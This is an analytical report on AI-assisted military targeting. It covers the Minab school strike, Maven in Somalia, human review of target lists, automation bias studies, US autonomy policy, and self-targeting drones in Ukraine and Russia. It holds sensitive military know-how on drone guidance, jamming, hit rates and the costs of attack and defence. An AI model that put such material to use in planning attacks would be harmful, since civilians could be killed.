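On 28 February 2026, the first day of the Iran campaign, US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Reported death tolls vary. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168, including more than 100 children under 12. Iranian state media counted 168 children and 14 teachers killed, according to KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter summary of a Bloomberg investigation, reports that at least 123 children died, with 150 to 175 deaths in total.

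The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's armed forces. Amnesty International's analysis of satellite images, which Livingstone cites, shows that the building was inside the base until a wall separated the two sometime between 2013 and 2016. Intelligence that still treated it as part of the base was therefore at least nine years out of date.

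According to The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026), the Defense Intelligence Agency's coding labelled the school a military target when the agency passed it to US Central Command. Central Command then used the old information to create the strike coordinates, KSL reports. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that three people told CNN that officials had, for the sake of "expediency", ignored repeated warnings to re-verify the old intelligence. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets.

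Early accounts put little blame on AI. The Washington Post's report, which The Inquirer (2026) carried in March, pointed to a probable intelligence error on the target list. In September, Bloomberg reported that officials involved in the Pentagon's internal review named over-reliance on AI as one cause, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and staff cuts. Erfan adds that the cuts had gutted the office responsible for protecting civilians. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

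These accounts are compatible. Even if the software didn't create the wrong label, staff may have trusted it too much, or skipped a check because a screen showed the target as ready. If CNN's sources are right, a computer system warned about the age of the data and people overrode it. Erfan's headline, that the Pentagon blamed AI for the strike, goes further than the evidence in the article. Nobody outside the inquiry can yet tell whether a slower process with more analysts would have noticed the school.

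An attacker must do what is feasible to verify a target, and Human Rights Watch argues in *Iran* (2026) that using outdated intelligence shows a failure to take all feasible precautions. The argument is strong because the wall had been visible from space for at least nine years. By July, members of Congress were demanding the inquiry's findings (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). In October, Bloomberg reported that the inquiry's report had been almost finished for months and that the defence secretary's advisers would hold it until after the 3 November elections, according to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026). O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released it by 26 November.

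### Somalia before and after Maven

Single cases can show how an error happened but not whether AI makes errors more or less common. The only public attempt to compare civilian harm before and after Maven's arrival concerns Somalia, where US forces have fought the armed group al-Shabaab. Manson reports that Maven reached the Baledogle airbase there in December 2017. Shabibi used Airwars' records of alleged US strikes to compare the two years before that month with the two years after. Bot Mutiny gives the results.

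| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

The last row follows from the first two. Deaths rose more than threefold, mostly because there were more strikes. At the old rate of deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The increase in strikes therefore accounts for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths, and the increase in deaths per strike accounts for the other 19. The shares in the third row imply only about 9 harmful strikes before Maven and a little over 30 after. With so few cases, the share could have risen by chance alone.

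Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump also designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Until then, US forces had needed near certainty that the target was present and that the strike would not harm civilians. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. Either change could raise both the number of strikes and the deaths per strike without any new software.

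Maven may account for some of the additional strikes, since its purpose was to find more targets faster. To separate the effects, researchers would need to compare strikes with and without Maven under the same rules, but the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it. Shabibi acknowledges that it is almost impossible to establish AI's role in enough cases to draw significant conclusions. The Intercept, a US news outlet, still ran the investigation under the title *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*. The order of events is accurate, but readers could easily misread the title as a finding that AI caused the rise.

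The death counts are also uncertain. The Intercept's *New Data Shows the U.S. Military Is Severely Undercounting Civilian Casualties* (2020) reports that in February 2020 Airwars put the number of civilians killed since 2007 at between 71 and 139, while US Africa Command acknowledged two. The new comparison gives a minimum of 104 for just four of those years, so Airwars has probably added cases or changed how it counts. If investigators looked harder at later strikes than at earlier ones, some of the rise would come from better reporting.

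The study therefore gives no good estimate of how much harm Maven caused, if any. It is more useful for challenging the claim that AI made the strikes safer, because nothing in the public record from Somalia supports that claim.

### Whether AI can reduce civilian harm

Palantir now puts civilian protection at the centre of its pitch, according to TIME's *Palantir's New Pitch* (2026). A spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology is critical to protecting civilians in war. The statement, as Bot Mutiny quotes it, contains no figures.

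There is still a reasonable case for targeting software. It could compare every entry on a target list with the latest satellite image and hold back those where a wall, a playground or a new entrance has appeared. At Minab, that comparison might have prevented the strike. Software could also keep watching a building after an officer has approved the attack, and alert the crew if people walk in. People make bad targeting decisions too, particularly when tired, frightened or angry. B., who had lost people in the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, told +972 Magazine that he trusted a statistical mechanism more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier.

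His own account shows how that advantage can disappear. Anger may not have affected the software's output, but officers chose the threshold, the length of the review and the number of civilians they would accept killing. By their account, they set all three permissively in the first weeks after the attack.

If software cuts an hour of sorting data to a minute, analysts could use the other 59 minutes to look for reasons not to strike, or to process 59 more targets. The reports from Gaza, and the US Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, suggest that commanders prefer more targets. A force that wants fewer civilian deaths would have to set a minimum review time and keep to it even when the queue of targets grows.

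To know whether AI reduces civilian harm, armed forces would have to make the assessments that Larry Lewis calls for. Attacks planned without AI also kill civilians, so the fair comparison is with what the same force would have done without the software. No armed force has published that comparison. AI probably can reduce civilian harm if a force uses it to check targets and does not let strikes increase in proportion to the time saved, but no public case shows a force doing this.

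### What to measure before and after use

A planner should ask for the numbers behind any single accuracy figure rather than accept the figure alone. The developer's own test is a start, but people who did not build the system should repeat it with examples they have labelled themselves.

| Measurement | Problem that it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Share of flagged targets that are right, at the threshold the force will use | Too many false alarms |
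| Share of real targets that the software misses | A list that looks clean because it is short |
| Both shares again for each terrain, season and sensor | Conditions unlike the training data |
| Agreement between the training labels and an outside recheck | Wrong or loose labels |
| Age of the newest evidence for each target | Stale data |
| Share of deliberately planted wrong targets that reviewers reject | Assumptions that nobody checks |
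| Civilians harmed, per strike and in total, with and without the software | Harm that tests before use did not predict |

Testers must measure the share of flagged targets that are correct in a population like the one where the force will fight. If half the people in their sample are combatants, they must recalculate that share for a city where 2 percent are. The planner should also ask for new figures whenever commanders lower the threshold for flagging a target, the developer updates the model, or the enemy changes its habits, for instance by swapping phones.

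Measuring harm after a system is used requires staff to record, before each strike, which programs contributed, what score the target received, how old the evidence was, and who reviewed it and for how long. After the strike, investigators need to establish who died, using evidence from survivors, hospitals and outside monitors as well as drone video. The gap in Somalia between two acknowledged deaths and at least 71 reported ones shows how much the answer can depend on whom investigators ask. Staff should also record the targets that reviewers rejected, because Gospel's developers lacked such examples.

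The military should have to act on these numbers. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, points out that no rule obliges the Pentagon, after grave civilian harm, to pause, bring in independent auditors and account publicly for what happened. A planner could write such a rule into the orders for a campaign and fix its trigger in advance. After a strike on a school, for example, staff would stop using every target whose evidence is at least as old as the evidence behind that strike until someone has checked it again. The pause need not cover the whole war. After Minab, it could have covered only buildings that analysts had last verified years earlier, while strikes on recently confirmed missile launchers continued.

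US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). Outsiders can count this year's strikes in Somalia, where Maven's models were first trained, but they have no official estimate of how many civilians those strikes killed.

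## Deciding what a person must approve

Officials reportedly overrode warnings about old data before the strike on the school in Minab, so a rule that only required a person somewhere in the process would not have prevented it. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not amount to control, because AI shortens the time in which anyone could intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). A planner therefore has to decide what the person approves, how long the review lasts and what evidence the reviewer sees.

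### Four levels of control

The strictest rule requires a person to approve each attack. A commander can instead approve a class of targets within a set area and time, such as any vehicle that switches on an air-defence radar inside a ten-kilometre square during the next two hours. The weapon then selects the individual vehicles. The commander must judge in advance what else in that square might fit the description, including things nobody has seen yet.

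Under human supervision, an operator can only stop an attack. At the loosest level, nobody has a role once the weapon is activated, because it has lost its link to the operator or acts too fast for anyone to step in. A commander who approves a class of targets can still have an operator supervise the weapon, or can leave it to work alone.

Americans for Responsible Innovation, a US advocacy group, uses a similar scale by Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre. The most important factor on that scale is the time between a fault and a person's correction. If a faulty gun attacks a wrong target every four seconds and its supervisor needs 20 seconds to notice and stop it, it will make about five wrong attacks. If an operator had to approve each attack, the same fault would produce only requests to attack wrong targets, and the damage would depend on how many the operator approved.

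### Air defence, planned strikes and ground combat

In air defence, the time available to decide depends on how fast the incoming weapon flies and how far away it is detected. A missile that flies at 300 metres a second and first appears on radar 6 kilometres away arrives in 20 seconds. If approval takes 10 seconds, the gun has only 10 left to hit it. Supervision is a reasonable choice for a ship at sea, where holding fire can kill the crew and few harmless objects approach at that speed. It is harder to justify near a busy airport or where friendly aircraft are returning to base.

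The case for having a person approve each attack is strongest for planned strikes. US air staff lock their target list 36 hours before operations begin, so half an hour of checking need not delay the strikes. Most of the targets are also buildings, which will not move in that time.

Fast ground combat is the hardest case, because soldiers may have seconds to react and civilians may be close by. The enemy may also jam the link between a weapon and its operator. Americans for Responsible Innovation calls jamming the strongest operational case for autonomy, since a weapon that needs approval becomes useless when the link fails. But without the link, nobody can recall a weapon that has made a mistake. Approving a class of targets makes most sense where the targets are distinctive and civilians have almost certainly left, such as along a trench line that both sides have shelled for months. In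 a town, approving each attack is safer, and it may take less time than it seems to. Scharre points out that the operator only has to authorise the target, because the weapon can steer itself.

### How many reviewers a campaign needs

The number of reviewers who must be on duty at any time is the number of targets a day times the minutes spent on each, divided by the 1,440 minutes in a day. A thousand targets, roughly the first day's count in Iran, would take 500 hours to review at 30 minutes each, which requires 21 reviewers on duty around the clock. If only two were on duty, they would have less than three minutes per target.

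| Minutes per target | Reviewers on duty for 340 targets a day | Reviewers on duty for 1,000 targets a day |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 3 |
| 10 | 3 | 7 |
| 30 | 8 | 21 |
| 60 | 15 | 42 |

The middle column uses the average pace of the Iran campaign. With eight-hour shifts and two days off a week, 21 posts need about 90 people. That is less than 5 percent of the nearly 2,000 staff that Maven saved in the Scarlet Dragon exercises. The harder problem may be finding 90 people who can read the imagery and know the area.

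The real requirement would be higher. Reviewers also spend time on targets they reject, so if they reject half, a thousand strikes require two thousand reviews and 42 posts. Targets also arrive in bursts, and if 100 come in at once, a team of 21 needs two and a half hours to review them.

Extra staff can shorten that queue, but they can't make a 30-minute check much faster unless they split it, for example by having one person look for nearby clinics while another checks the image's date. For a missile launcher that is about to move, the commander needs a shorter check that the staff have worked out beforehand.

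### Accepting bad advice and rejecting good advice

Even a reviewer with enough time may still judge a machine's advice poorly. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking, or to do nothing because the machine raised no alarm. The opposite tendency, algorithm aversion, is to reject good advice because it comes from a machine.

A high rejection rate does not prove that a reviewer is careful. Suppose 50 of 1,000 recommended targets are wrong. A reviewer who accepts everything lets all 50 through, while one who rejects a tenth of the targets at random stops, on average, only 5 of the 50 and also rejects 95 correct targets.

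*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports a May 2025 test of 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. It compares the cadets with 702 members of the public from nine countries, all aged 25 or younger and with some university education. These 702 people came from an earlier experiment, in which Horowitz and Kahn (2024) gave the same task to 9,000 adults in 2022.

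Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or to an enemy, using the taper of its wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they did ten rounds with a time limit of 10 or 7 seconds and part of the aircraft hidden. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice from what the researchers described as an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right. They also told participants either that the adviser had been tested extensively or that testing was still under way.

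In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice 3.9 percent of the time and the public 9.0 percent, counting rounds in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, cadets had an estimated 8.3 percent chance of following it and the public 18.2 percent, after adjusting for age, sex, practice scores, and knowledge of and trust in AI. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 4.4 to 12.1 and 15.0 to 21.3, do not overlap. Cadets also changed their answers nearly twice as often for a well-tested AI as for one still in testing, while the public changed theirs about equally often for both.

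This is encouraging, but it doesn't show that West Point's training caused the difference. The cadets got 77 percent of the practice rounds right. The public got only 52 percent, barely better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. Adjusting for practice scores may not fully remove that difference. The 2022 experiment had suggested that people who know a little about AI are the most prone to overconfidence in it. The cadets knew more about AI than the public did, but in the new comparison AI background did not predict who followed bad advice. The cadets were also students answering a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, so their results may not apply to tired officers in a war.

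Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which would make distrust far more common than excessive trust. That figure is probably much too high. They counted 516 such rounds for the cadets, about as many as all the easier rounds with AI advice, so the count appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with a cadet's correct first answer and the cadet kept it, which is not distrust. The researchers acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer.

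In earlier research, people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. If that holds for targeting, better software will make fewer errors, but reviewers will miss a larger share of them. Planting known wrong targets in the queue would help keep reviewers alert.

Staff can trust software too much because of their own bias or because a commander orders them to. Kahn and colleagues think Israel's use of Lavender was closer to the second case, and that the early reports of reviews lasting only seconds were probably wrong.

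### The Vincennes and the Patriot shootdowns

Crews made both kinds of mistake long before modern AI. In July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Patriot crews shot down friendly aircraft. Americans for Responsible Innovation retells two of these cases from a study by John Hawley, an Army researcher who worked on Patriot for decades. In one, a crew hit a British Tornado jet less than ten seconds after detecting it. The Army then ordered crews to keep their launchers on standby, so that firing would take a deliberate human step.

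That safeguard failed in the next case. An officer ordered the launchers to ready status, intending only to prepare them, and the system automatically attacked another friendly aircraft. Hawley writes that the officer either did not know that the order would do this or forgot it in the heat of the moment. If he didn't realise that he was giving permission to fire, a few more seconds might not have helped, but a separate firing command and regular practice with it probably would have.

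More trust in the machine might have saved the airliner and more doubt might have saved the jets, so training that pushes crews in only one direction would make the other mistake more likely. Crews need to know when the system tends to be wrong and what they can check in the seconds they have.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main US rule is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in November 2012 and updated in January 2023. The 2023 version requires weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, cite a Congressional Research Service analyst who explains that this means human involvement in broader decisions about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander can meet the standard by assessing an area and activating a weapon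 that then operates autonomously. In principle, the directive allows all four levels of control.

Garamone (2023) reports in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* that the directive also requires people who authorise or operate these weapons to use appropriate care and follow the law of war, safety rules and rules of engagement. Autonomous weapons normally also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before deployment. The deputy secretary of defence can waive this review for an urgent military need.

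Basumallik and colleagues write that the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of any waiver. The unclassified notice must include a description of the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. Congress may therefore learn of a waiver only after forces have begun to use the weapon.

The directive also barely covers software that only proposes targets, even though a bad recommendation can get people killed. A House bill would extend the directive to mission planning and target selection, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. CSIS goes further, proposing to treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system. The Senate's bill would forbid using AI to plan attacks without "appropriate levels of human judgment", but NOTUS's *The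 U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't explain what that judgment would involve.

President Trump set a deadline in June for updating the directive. It passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued the new text. Other decisions this year have favoured speed. In a January memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the risks of imperfect alignment". In April the Pentagon approved a targeting doctrine that gives AI a larger role in designating targets, according to Bloomberg reporting summarised in *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026).

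A Pentagon official told NOTUS that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The 2023 directive does not require this, though it may be current practice. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned in a letter to Hegseth that a rapid rewrite of the directive could endanger US troops and allies, and asked what the Pentagon would do to reduce the risk if it shortened testing or limited operators' judgement (Gallego, 2026). Horowitz, who worked on the 2023 update as a Pentagon official, is less worried about the revision because he trusts the military to want reliable weapons. He would still like Congress to put the human role in law. The Pentagon can rewrite a directive without a vote, so a law would be harder to change.

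Britain's defence ministry set a standard of "appropriate human oversight" in Joint Service Publication 936, published in November 2024. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, wider British doctrine includes "meaningful human control" through human involvement that suits the context. "Control" sounds stricter than the American "judgment", but a commander would still have to decide what suits the context. Neither formula specifies how long a review should take or what the reviewer must check.

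### Setting a minimum review time

Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks. Commanders could waive the rule if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond immediately would be exempt. The group argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that their understanding improves until about seven. Its evidence includes a laboratory study of how quickly drivers of automated cars understand the traffic around them, but judging whether a man with a phone is a combatant surely takes longer.

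The group calls five seconds a bare minimum, but that would achieve little in its own examples. It says the difference between manual and automatic modes becomes meaningless with ten seconds or less, as in the Patriot cases, and Patriot would probably qualify for the exemption anyway. Five seconds is also far too short for planned strikes, since one person could approve a thousand targets in 83 minutes without breaking the rule. The rule would do more to stop a force from quietly removing people from attacks that aren't urgent, because commanders would have to ask for an exception.

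A letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which a person must approve each target with enough time and information for genuine judgement. This is closer to what a reviewer needs, but how much is enough would differ greatly between a headquarters and a trench.

Critics of such limits reply that delay gets people killed when the enemy is faster. Whether they are right depends on the length of the delay and the kind of fight. A mortar that fires ten rounds a minute fires less than one round during a five-second delay, but 30 during a three-minute delay. If a missile is 20 seconds away, even five seconds uses up a quarter of the time left to respond. The objection is weak when the target is a building that has stood in the same place for years, unless something inside it is about to move or be used. Staff in the Iran campaign could probably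 have checked the school in Minab again without losing anything by the delay.

A single minimum review time for all attacks would therefore be either too short to protect civilians or too long to protect soldiers. A planner could instead set minimums by type of target and specify what the reviewer must check in that time. For a building in a town, the order might require 30 minutes, a recent image and a search for schools and clinics. For a mortar that is still firing, it might require only a check of the live video for nearby civilians. Missile defence would have no minimum, but the crew would have to load the routes of civilian and friendly aircraft before switching to supervised mode. Commanders could waive the minimums in an emergency if they recorded each waiver and the reason for it. If they waived the minimum for half the buildings they attacked, their superiors would know either that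 it was wrong or that the commanders were ignoring it.

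## Planning for drones that find and attack targets themselves

A minimum review time helps only if the reviewer can still stop the weapon. In Ukraine, both armies jam the radio links to each other's drones, so developers have written software that lets a drone finish an attack without its pilot. Some drones now select the target too.

### From remote control to swarms

The pilot of an ordinary attack drone watches live video from its camera and steers it by radio or fibre-optic cable. The most common kind is the small, cheap first-person-view (FPV) drone. If a jammer blocks the radio signal near the target, the pilot loses control and the drone usually misses.

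With terminal guidance, the pilot picks out a truck on the screen, and software then steers the drone towards it even if the link fails. CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes Ukrainian software modules that do this and fit many drones, from small FPVs to long-range models. A person has still approved the attack on that particular truck, even if nobody can call it off once the link fails.

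Operators of a self-targeting drone approve only an area and a class of targets. The software then looks for something that matches.

A drone can navigate autonomously without selecting its own target, either by comparing the ground with stored images or by flying to coordinates that someone entered before launch. News reports often confuse navigation with target selection. Rozouvan (2026), in *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes*, cites a Russian security source as confirming that Ukraine uses autonomously guided drones, but the source was describing drones that mostly fly preset routes. Planners need to ask who or what selected the final target.

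In a swarm, the drones also coordinate with one another. Scharre told the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez in October 2025 that 10,000 drones finding targets independently would be very different from 10,000 that cooperate. If ten drones each pick one of ten identical trucks at random and none misses, they hit only 6.5 different trucks on average, because some drones pick the same one. If they divide the trucks among themselves, they hit all ten. To do that they have to exchange messages, which again gives the enemy a signal to jam. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*, a swarm depends on AI for communication between drones, targeting and the division of tasks.

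### What forces use in late 2026

Pilots still fly most drones in Ukraine, and the two sides launch thousands a day at each other, according to Reuters' *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026). But terminal guidance is spreading quickly. According to the military newsletter Trench Art (2026), it came into large-scale use on Ukrainian FPVs in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026.

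The best-known of the longer-range models is the Hornet, made by the US company Perennial Autonomy. A defence source told Rozouvan that Hornets can fly more than 200 kilometres and that Ukraine had launched more than 10,000 in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. That is about 110 a day. TechRadar's *Ex-Google CEO is key to Ukraine's most formidable drone weapon to date* gives a price of $5,000 each, or $50 million for 10,000.

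It is unclear how much the Hornet does by itself. A reference work that Rozouvan cites describes autonomous detection, tracking and engagement of targets. Modern Ghana's *How a kamikaze drone partially operated by AI is attacking Russian convoys* (2026) does not establish what part AI plays in the decision to strike, because the manufacturer would not comment on the piloting system and the Ukrainian army did not reply to questions. Ukraine's stated principle is to keep a human in the loop, but an operator could claim to follow it whether they pick out a convoy or only a stretch of road.

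There is better evidence that Russia has used a self-targeting drone. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reports that operators had programmed the drone to fly to the station and that its software then selected the exact target, most likely propane tanks. The onboard computer was unencrypted, so investigators could read it, and they found the terrain images that guided the drone and the kinds of object it would attack. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called it the first documented case of a Russian drone of this type killing civilians.

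The case is poor evidence that self-targeting is accurate, because the drone hit a wall on its way to the tanks. Software did not pick the petrol station, but nobody approved the final target, and nobody could have stopped the drone when a 19-year-old student ran from it.

Ukraine may have done something similar two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) relays an unconfirmed report that Ukrainian drones killed Russian soldiers without human oversight in a test near the town of Chasiv Yar around mid-2024. Kramer also reports that Ukraine has tested systems that choose their own targets.

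Kryzhanivska (2026) reports in *Ukraine Drone Brief* that Russian drones with autonomous guidance struck Kyiv on 2 December, and that some Russian designs can find, select and strike targets without an operator. Analysts she cites think the recent daytime attacks are partly meant to train and calibrate these systems. Russia also tries to keep people in control of drones at long range. Moroziuk (2026) reports in *'Very difficult to defeat'* that Russia's long-range attack drones now carry cameras and use mesh networks, in which each drone can relay signals for the others. Such drones form a swarm only if they also coordinate their attacks.

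Swarms remain rare in combat. In September 2025 the Indian news site Firstpost, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that three Ukrainian drones had flown to a Russian position and coordinated the timing of their strike with one another. Israel's armed forces had already described flying drone swarms over Gaza in 2021, though Firstpost called the Ukrainian attack a first. Both cases involved only a handful of drones, whereas Scharre has thousands in mind and expects that change to take decades.

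Israel has also had a self-targeting weapon since around 1990. The Harpy circles over an area and dives at enemy radars that switch on, and Israel later sold it to China. Radars are easier to target than vehicles because the weapon can detect their signals, while software has to tell an army truck from a civilian one by its appearance. China has shown swarms in tests and on state television but has not used them in a war, so outsiders know little about how well they would work. US forces are practising with the Hornet, a drone the Ukrainian army uses. The US Army flew Hornets at an exercise in Poland in May, according to Defence Blog's *U.S. Army deploys combat-proven Hornet strike drone* (2026), and one was launched at a Marine exercise in California in July.

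### How much terminal guidance improves the hit rate

A Ukrainian official said in July 2024 that most FPV drone units hit their targets 30 to 50 percent of the time and that new pilots might manage only 10 percent, mainly because of jamming. The official predicted that AI would raise the hit rate to about 80 percent, The Christian Science Monitor reported.

| Who or what flies the drones | Hit rate | Hits from 1,000 drones | Drones per hit |
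|---|---|---|---|
| New pilots, at worst | 10% | 100 | 10 |
| Most units | 30–50% | 300–500 | 2–3.3 |
| AI guidance (forecast) | 80% | 800 | 1.25 |

If the forecast was right, AI makes an average unit roughly twice as effective and the weakest new pilots eight times as effective. The gain for weak new pilots may matter more, because both armies hunt drone pilots and the replacements need time to learn. It could also let a force expand its drone units without waiting for years of training.

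The 80 percent figure was a prediction by an official on one side of the war, and a hit does not always destroy the target. Public data for 2026 cover launches and confirmed strikes rather than the share of drones that hit. Before copying Ukraine's purchases, a planner should ask Ukrainian units for their hit rates with and without the software, against the same kind of target and under the same jamming.

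### Jammed drones over a city

Jamming used to stop drones with little downside for the defender, but it can be dangerous against drones that find their own targets. Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's president, said on 2 December that jamming in Kyiv forces Russian drones to select targets with their onboard systems, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026). Skuratov (2026), in *Росія дедалі частіше б’є по Києву дронами із виявленням цілей*, a Ukrainian summary of a Financial Times report, adds Beskrestnov's explanation that under the standard program the drone keeps searching for a target as long as it has fuel, while under another it strikes anywhere.

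The next day, a jet-powered drone hit the roof of a shopping centre in a residential part of Kyiv and killed at least four people. It is unclear whether jamming affected the drone or whether its software selected the building. Beskrestnov speaks for one side, but his account fits what investigators found on the computer in Zaporizhzhia.

Kyiv's defenders may still be right to jam drones if most of the jammed ones come down in fields or miss a power station. They can check by recording where jammed drones land and comparing the damage with what unjammed drones cause. A city with open country or water on the enemy's side could place its jammers further out, so that drones lose their links before they reach the suburbs.

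The attacker has more control over the outcome. An order to use self-targeting drones should set the area, the hours, the class of targets, and what each drone does if it finds nothing or loses its link. The safest default is usually to land somewhere empty without exploding. Testers should fly the drones against ambulances, buses and farm lorries as well as army trucks, and do so with the link cut, since the software then has to work alone. No treaty covers such weapons, so each force mostly decides these details itself.

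### Constant observation and static fronts

Drones have made it very hard to gather troops unseen. Scharre told Rodriguez that soldiers in Ukraine cannot mass for an assault, because drones overhead reveal where it will come and the defenders prepare for it. He thinks this is one of several reasons the front moves so little. *Intermediate-Range Strike Drones* (2026), from the Singapore research school RSIS, describes the forward areas as static kill zones, where FPV drones have almost entirely replaced attack helicopters in the strike role.

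It also cites a 2025 NATO exercise in which Ukrainian drone operators, playing the enemy, simulated destroying 17 armoured vehicles and so neutralised two battalions in a day. The result is alarming for NATO, but an exercise cannot show how the units would adapt after their first week of losses. Soldiers on both sides in Ukraine have grown used to countering FPV drones.

Longer-range drones extend the danger to the roads that supply the front. President Zelensky said that Ukraine had quadrupled its strikes beyond 20 kilometres between February and April 2026. RSIS counts 130 such strikes on Russian supply vehicles in May, when Russia lost more ground than it gained for the first time in years. RSIS credits the drones with tilting the war in Ukraine's favour. The timing is consistent with that, but 130 strikes in a month is not many against an army holding a 1,200-kilometre front, and the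 total would still be small if analysts had missed most of them.

A sceptical newsletter, Events in Ukraine (2026), cites a pro-Ukrainian analyst's estimate that drones hit at most 1 to 5 percent of vehicles on key roads. How serious that is depends on what the estimate measures. If it is the risk on each trip, a truck that makes 30 trips has a 26 to 79 percent chance of being hit, and few armies could replace trucks or drivers at the upper rate. If it is the share hit in a month, the Russian army can probably sustain the losses. The newsletter also cites the view of the Ukrainian outlet Strana that there would have to be tens or hundreds of times more mid-range strikes to make a big difference at the front.

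Strikes on supply depots have declined, most likely because Russian commanders split their stores among smaller sites. This protects the stores but makes resupply slower and more complicated, so the drones hinder Russian forces even when they destroy less.

Some researchers doubt that drones are a revolution in warfare. Antonio Calcara and colleagues argued in *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022) that drones did well in Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh mainly where air defences were weak or badly run. In *Back in the Trenches* (2023), the political scientist Stephen Biddle argued that results in Ukraine resembled those of earlier wars, in which troops survived new weapons by dispersing and digging in, and suffered heavy losses when they didn't.

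Both works predate the wide use of terminal guidance. Trench Art notes that jamming gave another early critic, a drone pilot called Jajcay, good reason for doubt at the time, but that it is a weaker reason now. Biddle's point about dispersal has held up better, as the Russian depots suggest. An infantry battalion should therefore still learn to hide, spread out and dig, but it can no longer assume it will need to do so only near the front.

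### The cost of attack and defence

The war in the Black Sea is the clearest case of cheap weapons defeating expensive ones. By Scharre's account, Ukraine spent a few tens of millions of dollars on small explosive boats, sank or damaged several warships worth hundreds of millions, and effectively neutralised Russia's fleet there. The exchange favoured Ukraine by perhaps ten to one. But the boats were largely remote-controlled, and Ukraine sank the fleet's flagship, the Moskva, with missiles. The campaign supports buying cheap uncrewed weapons, but it is little evidence on whether they should select their own targets.

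Aircraft on the ground are vulnerable too. In June 2025 Ukraine used lorries to smuggle 117 small drones close to Russian air bases, then attacked parked bombers. Ukraine said it hit 41 aircraft, while US officials estimated about 20. Even 20 is a lot of aircraft to hit with 117 small drones. Air forces can make similar attacks harder by building shelters and searching lorries.

Defenders often pay more than attackers. A PAC-3 MSE, the newest interceptor missile for the Patriot system, costs the US Army about $4 million, as much as 800 Hornet drones. Ukraine launched 10,000 Hornets in three months, and together they cost about as much as a dozen of these missiles.

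A sensible commander would fire a Patriot at a Hornet only if nothing else could stop it. The average cost of stopping a drone is the interceptor's price divided by its chance of hitting. Suppose an interceptor drone costs $5,000 and hits half the time. Stopping a Hornet then costs $10,000 on average, twice what the attacker spent on it. But if the Hornet had an even chance of destroying a $100,000 fuel truck, stopping it saved $50,000 on average, so the defender was right to fire. The price ratio becomes decisive when money, factory capacity or stocks run short, as stocks of interceptor missiles did around the Strait of Hormuz in July.

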